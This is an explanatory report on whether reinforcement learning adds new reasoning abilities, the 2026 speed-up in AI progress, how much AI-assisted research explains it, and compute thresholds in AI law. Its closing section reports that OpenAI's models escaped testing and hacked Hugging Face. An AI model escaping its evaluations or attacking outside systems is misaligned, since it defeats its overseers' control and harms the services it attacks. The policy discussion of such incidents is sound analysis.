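Suppose a test has two problems and the models have these invented chances of success on each attempt:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve the second problem. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection, Omni-MATH:

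| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came in the first 150 training steps, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) hardly changed. After that, pass@256 fell steadily and pass@1 rose only slightly. Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's.

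On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when given up to 1,024 attempts, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use successful approaches it already had.

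GRPO's dependence on the model's own answers could explain this. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of eight answers has only about a 4% chance of containing a correct one. Distillation doesn't have this limitation, because the student learns from solutions it might never have found on its own. In the same experiments, a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

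### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that pass@k can reward guessing when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model could therefore look more capable just because its answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing could explain the result. They removed AIME problems that the model could occasionally guess without showing any reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Programming tests showed the same pattern, and a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result,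 though the hand checks covered very few problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and answer are correct. On this measure, the paper concludes that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

High pass@k also isn't much use to someone who can't tell which of 256 answers is right. For that person, a model that solves a problem 80% of the time instead of 1% has gained an ability, even if the base model could have found the solution in enough attempts.

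Another reply is that Yue and colleagues trained too briefly and on too few kinds of problems. ProRL, an NVIDIA project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Hochlehnert and colleagues could confirm the gains of only a few models, including ProRL's, but they measured ordinary accuracy rather than pass@k.

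Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because it lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run. ProRL also used several methods to keep training stable and stop the model's answers from becoming too similar, and it trained on a wider range of tasks. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues asked how far reinforcement learning can take a given model. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They measured the average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted this curve to each run:

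R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method with a lower ceiling can look better in a short run. In this invented example, both methods start at 30% and have B = 2. Method X has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, while Method Y has a ceiling of 61% and reaches its halfway point at 3,000.

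| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 48% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 58% |

A researcher who stopped at 3,000 GPU-hours and compared only the scores would choose X. Fitting the curve to both runs could show that Y has the higher ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues found that several changes raised the ceiling on performance, including longer answers, larger batches and a larger model. Other changes, such as the method of normalising advantages, mainly affected how quickly performance approached that ceiling. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

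A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted results up to 45,000. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but both tests extended the curve less than threefold, much less than many pretraining extrapolations do.

The experiments also show that a change's effect can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% by calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers in an early recipe. Removing the same change from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. They think the extra precision mainly corrects numerical errors that do more damage with the older training methods. How much credit the extra precision gets therefore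 depends heavily on which experiment is used. Most of ScaleRL's other components also affected speed more than the ceiling when removed one at a time.

The ceilings are less certain than the short-range forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared Khatri and colleagues' curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling and rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and their forecasts up to twice the compute were reliable in maths but less so in coding and planning. Runs that end before performance levels off therefore can't establish where the ceiling is, or whether there is one within reach.

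A ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of training problems. Because it describes average success, a higher ceiling could mean that the model solves more problems or solves the same ones more consistently.

### New abilities from old skills

The choice between sharpening and new abilities may be too simple. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. The arithmetic is the same as for a 30-token answer under exact-match scoring. A base model that gets each of 30 steps right 70% of the time completes them all about once in 44,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost never produce a success. If training raises the rate per step to 97%, the model solves the problem about 40% of the time, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already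 do.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment fits this account. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better in a single attempt than the original model did in the best of 16. They attribute this to the model applying its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. However, sixteen attempts is a small number for this comparison, and Llama did not beat its original model's best-of-16 result.

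*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve in many attempts, provides help from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The teacher's help is a confounder, since Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend what a student can solve. The combination works, but reinforcement learning alone may not have produced the new abilities.

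*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) described it as still debated in October 2026 whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly sharpens existing ones. There is good evidence that short training runs mainly sharpen existing abilities, at least in small models and on problems with a single checkable answer. It is harder to test whether this holds with much more training. Khatri and colleagues note that compute for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

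The leading models of 2026 can solve research problems in mathematics far beyond any model in these experiments. Repeating Yue and colleagues' test on these newer models would require access to their base models, which developers generally keep private. It would also require problems hard enough that the base models fail even after thousands of attempts.

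## The faster progress of 2026: rival explanations and rival forecasts

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses that start falling much faster early that year. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, released them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as part of a proposal for shared limits based on loss. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase.

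METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the lines give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide partly because the second line covers less than a year.

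The ratio is also large because the first line is so flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. If OpenAI's pretraining had improved steadily over those years, the same progress in 2026 would look much less dramatic.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with the company's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three unreleased models at the end of the curve. The latest, from November, has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released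 model at the time. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, and only roughly.

### Capability scores sped up at different times

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026, though the ECI shows earlier ones. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, separates the ECI trend by company. It finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

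| Company | Measure | When progress sped up | Size of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ECI | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times |
| Anthropic | ECI | Late 2025 | About 2 times |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | February 2026 | 4 to 10 times |
| Anthropic | Pretraining loss | During 2026 | Less clear |

Loss and capability can change independently because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the Anthropic response, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss doesn't reflect this later training. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

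| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have about the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

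In early December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for why OpenAI's loss bends in 2026 and the indices do not. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores rise with this skill as well as with better pretraining. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI gained 12 points in 2025 from better use of tokens and 3 from lower loss, then 4 and 11 points in 2026. Its score would rise by 15 points in both years, even though the main source of the gains had changed. METR published the idea as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

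### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

Reinforcement learning can't explain the break in a base model's loss unless it changes what goes into pretraining, for instance by supplying synthetic text. The other possible explanations are larger training runs, better methods, training data that more closely resemble the test, and a measurement error.

One account attributes the faster progress to both larger training runs and better methods. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed its problems all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. Spud and GPT-6.2 are about five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to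 scale up again, using chips it had accumulated while pretraining was stuck. gw considers this the default explanation, which other explanations have to improve on, but doesn't claim that it definitely happened.

This account explains both the flat line before February and the steep one after it without a new source of progress. It also fits Anthropic's curve, because a company whose pretraining never stalled would show a smaller bend. But much of the evidence is about timing, and Brockman's remark doesn't separate the effect of OpenAI's research from that of its extra compute.

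A rough calculation estimates the compute needed without better methods. Suppose the loss is 0.90 and its reducible part falls as compute to the power of −0.09, close to the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers. Lowering the loss by 0.156 then takes about 8 times as much compute if all of it is reducible, and about 64 times as much if 0.40 of it is unavoidable. A company catching up after two years might manage an 8-fold increase in a year, but a 64-fold increase would be much harder. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell which case is closer, and an exponent from small models and ordinary text may not apply to its code.

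Better architectures and training methods would lower the loss at the same compute. The best hint that they matter is a statement by Anthropic's chief architect that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This is evidence about Anthropic's methods, including any improvements to its data, rather than OpenAI's. Neither company has published a direct measurement of the gain, which would compare an old and a new recipe trained on the same data at several compute budgets.

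The choice of test text could also exaggerate the acceleration. If OpenAI added much more code to its training data in 2026, particularly code in the style its engineers use, the loss on its own codebase would fall faster than the loss on novels or news. The same would happen if the held-out files contained AI-written code and newer models had trained on more such code. ECI shows no break, which is as consistent with this explanation as with METR's. Anthropic's curve is a poor check because Anthropic also tests on its own code. A much better check would be to run the same 13 models on several other kinds of text.

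### Could the bend be a measurement error?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set could easily be unrepresentative, but every model was tested on the same files, so an unlucky selection should shift all their losses in a similar way. It is unlikely to produce a bend in one particular month unless the newer models are unusually good at the kind of code in the test set.

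Another concern, reported by Mowshowitz, is that the curve doesn't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. The new tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

If the new tokenizer uses 5% fewer tokens on this code, a loss of 0.90 per new token would be equivalent to 0.855 per old token (0.90 × 0.95). The difference of 0.045 is about two years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. Correcting for it would raise that rate to roughly 0.036 a year and shrink the 2026 speed-up from seven times to about four.

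So a missing correction could make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it can't produce the steep fall after February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again around then. Publishing the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would remove the problem.

### Why Anthropic's models improved faster

METR had already studied Anthropic's acceleration in more detail. From August to October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration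 to AI assistance. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. The reasons for the 80% figure are even harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

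nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for the late-2025 break. OpenAI's trend steepened about twofold in 2024, and few people credited AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar amount a year or so later. If AI-assisted research had caused the second break, one might expect OpenAI, which also has strong coding agents, to have sped up a second time. Instead, each company had a single speed-up of about the same size, which is what one would expect if Anthropic had scaled up reinforcement learning later.

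Epoch AI has some evidence that the 2024 break came from changes in post-training and the way models answer. Reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and greater use of compute when answering all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Progress sped up at that time on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there stayed on its old trend because recent reinforcement learning had focused on other kinds of work.

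nostalgebraist's argument has a weakness, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 10 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about the same loss, well before late 2025. If most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, Anthropic was already benefiting from it before its trend broke. The explanation therefore needs a later and larger scale-up at Anthropic, for which the public evidence is mainly the shape of the curve.

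The two accounts could also both be partly right. METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but not most of the initial acceleration. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster trend, with AI assistance sustaining it later. A single trend line fitted to the whole year would look the same whether this happened or one cause produced all of the acceleration.

Model size is another confounder. The pseudonymous *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump plus a moderate acceleration is harder to rule out with so few models, and it would mean that AI assistance accounts for less of the faster progress.

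### How much faster AI would have to make researchers

Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling the speed of research. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add up. If the two used to contribute equally and compute growth stays the same, efficiency growth has to triple for overall progress to double. For example, if each contributed one unit of growth a year, raising the total from two to four would take three units from efficiency. If efficiency used to contribute two-thirds of progress, its growth would have to rise 2.5-fold.

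Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Raising that rate two- to threefold then requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic staff report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but this agreement is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating such effects. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, a firmer number that gives only a lower bound on the productivity gain.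 METR's *Notes* page summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but disputes the 80% share. METR had ruled out compute for training the finished models as the cause, whereas Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for research. It uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

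research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

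The formula shows why the share falls so far. If labour and compute both double, labour's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale is 55%, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But there is no single correct way to divide the gain, as with the bricks and mortar in Lewontin's wall. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then removing the AI would remove much of the compute too, and an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI might reasonably credit AI with both. An estimate of what a cap on research compute would do should count them separately, which is why Tadepalli thinks the result favours such caps.

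### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

Anthropic's policy depends on this attribution. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. A company could therefore agree that the rate of progress had doubled and still place itself below the threshold by attributing the acceleration to something else.

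Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

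By the August report, that possibility had become the main issue. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for going public that autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

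### Three forecasts from the same past

Forecasts differ greatly depending on the explanation chosen. Suppose a company's capability index rose by 15 points a year until a year ago, then by 30 points in the past year, and is now 160. These invented numbers are close to METR's fit for Anthropic, whose recent trend is about 29 points a year. The table extends the example by two years under three explanations.

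| Why the past year was faster | Gain next year | Gain the year after | Index after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off improvement, now finished | 15 | 15 | 190 |
| Faster growth in compute, which continues | 30 | 30 | 220 |
| AI-assisted research, with the pace doubling every year | 60 | 120 | 340 |

All three exactly match the past yearly figures. After two years, the highest forecast is 150 points above the lowest, more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. An index built from today's benchmarks might not be meaningful at 340.

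A one-off improvement could come from repairing the pretraining process, as in gw's account, or from the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning. Such changes raise capability without permanently raising its growth rate. The middle forecast requires compute to keep growing at the new, faster rate. If compute growth returned to its old rate after one year, the index would reach 205 instead of 220.

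The third forecast requires each generation of models to speed up research enough to double the pace of progress again. By Cotra's reasoning, a boost to labour that levelled off at tenfold would raise growth only temporarily, because new discoveries get harder. The index might then end up between 190 and 220, even though AI had caused the whole acceleration. With research compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula implies that each further doubling of research speed requires 3.5 times as much labour.

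Forecasters disagree about how likely compounding is. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But seeing no bottleneck during one doubling is limited evidence about the next several. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects that another burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

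In the example, the forecasts would differ clearly within six months, with the index at about 168, 175 or 190. The unreleased models that both companies tested in November already have lower losses than their predecessors, which is some evidence against a one-off improvement that had ended by then. New scores would show the pace of progress but not its cause, since a gain of 30 points in a year could come from compute or from AI assistance that only just keeps up with harder problems.

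Loss is a poor scale for this kind of extrapolation because it can't fall below zero, and its unavoidable part sets an even higher floor. Starting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876, a steady fall of 0.156 a year would reach zero in under six years. A forecaster would do better to convert the losses into compute-equivalent gains first, but that requires a scaling sweep from the company.

### What the companies could disclose

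Outsiders can't run that sweep on OpenAI's or Anthropic's recipes, because the recipes, data and base models are private. They also couldn't afford the largest runs. An experiment with open models could show that a new method helps, but not whether OpenAI used it or how much it contributed to the fall in 2026.

The companies could test most of the explanations themselves. OpenAI could separate the effects of data, methods and compute by training its 2025 and 2026 recipes on both years' data at several modest budgets, much as Patel and Han did with public recipes, and then publish only the compute-equivalent gains. It could also release each model's training compute and its loss per byte on several kinds of text that an outside evaluator had kept secret. If the bend appeared only on code, closer training data would be the most likely cause.

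For reinforcement learning, Anthropic could publish benchmark scores for the same base model at several stages of post-training, with a fixed limit on output tokens. The date and compute used for each stage would show whether a large scale-up came just before the late-2025 break.

The effect of AI assistance is harder to isolate, because it influences both which methods researchers find and how fast they find them. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using either its newest models or models from a year earlier, give both groups the same compute for experiments, and compare the efficiency gains they find. This would measure the effect on individual projects, though teams share ideas and a few discoveries may account for most of the progress. Companies could more easily publish yearly totals for research staff and research compute, which would allow a direct test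 of Tadepalli's argument.

Both companies have commercial reasons to withhold such figures. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss series gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. The most informative disclosure would be the measured gain from each change to the training recipe, but competitors could use it to decide which changes to copy. An evaluator with access could instead publish separate totals for the gains from data, methods and compute without naming the techniques, along with the range of results from different ways of dividing the credit.

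## Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislators have had to write rules for advanced AI without access to figures that companies keep private. Several have used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Such a threshold works only to the extent that training compute determines what a model can do.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

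A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it.

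In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission tells developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including post-training and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁴ to write synthetic training text. Pretraining alone is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above it. Developers can calculate the total from the time their chips ran or from the size of the network and dataset, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

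A company that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than that.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026. It mainly delays the rules for high-risk uses of AI, bans certain sexual deepfakes and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies.

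### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

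The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so two companies could disagree about whether to count the compute that produced it. The law also attaches many of its duties to individual models. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish this report for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵.

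New York's RAISE Act also uses a 10²⁶ threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for frontier models.

### The case for a threshold and the case against

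The main case for thresholds comes from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. Compute correlates with capability and risk, and developers can calculate it before training starts because they have to plan and pay for the chips. Outsiders can check the figure against records from data centres or cloud providers. Compute is also difficult to fake. A developer could deliberately score badly on a benchmark to avoid regulation, but cutting training compute usually makes the model worse.

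Heim and Koessler want compute to be only a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results should help determine which safeguards the model needs. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators will have to update the threshold.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that thresholds as currently designed will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker says the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. At the time, nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

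One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Llama took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Hooker also objects that thresholds miss gains from better data and extra compute when a model is used. If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker would prefer ones that adjust as the field changes and combine compute with other measures.

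Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker mainly about how much of a model's capability comes from its training compute. Heim and Koessler can cite the smooth fall in loss as training compute increases, while Hooker can cite the factors that shift a model away from that trend.

Both can be right because the strength of the correlation depends on the range of models compared. Compute clearly separates a model trained with 10²³ FLOP from one trained with 10²⁶. It is much less reliable for comparing 5 × 10²⁵ with 2 × 10²⁶, where a fourfold difference in how efficient the methods are would cancel the difference in compute. Differences of that size occur between companies, as with GPT-5 and Grok 4. A threshold is therefore good at excluding the thousands of small models that need no attention, but it can easily misclassify models near it.

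### Raise the figure or lower it?

In Europe, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, calls the threshold outdated and reports that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months.

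Technical progress is a reason to raise the threshold in Europe and, as Anthropic argues, to lower it in the United States, depending on which models the law is meant to cover. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that can do a particular kind of harm has to fall as methods improve.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.1-fold a year, its historical trend, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to rise to 1.7 × 10²⁶ to keep up with the largest runs, or fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ to keep covering the same capabilities. These figures differ by a factor of about 150.

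The AI Act's wording favours raising the threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

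### Anthropic's disclosure

In the statement mentioned in the previous section, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the statement.

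McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, not just more compute, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more algorithm research. McCandlish therefore argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

The disclosure is strong evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses capable models, but weaker evidence about why those models are capable, because McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and no measurement of the gain from algorithms. McCandlish's "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer's page, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold.

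Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller models may have learned partly from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's training compute would leave out some of the compute its abilities depended on, and part of the credit given to algorithms would belong to the larger model's training run. The total includes post-training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification from McCandlish. Uncounted reinforcement learning therefore can't explain the low figures.

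backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large groups of chips. A secret project might need fewer chips than the negotiators had assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Both numbers are Nesov's guesses.

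Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the hack. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for this gap, which became public in 2026. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

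A lower threshold might not have been enough to cover it, because SB 53 narrowly defines the safety incidents that developers must report. Most of the categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a hack that injured nobody could fall outside the law however much compute the model had used.

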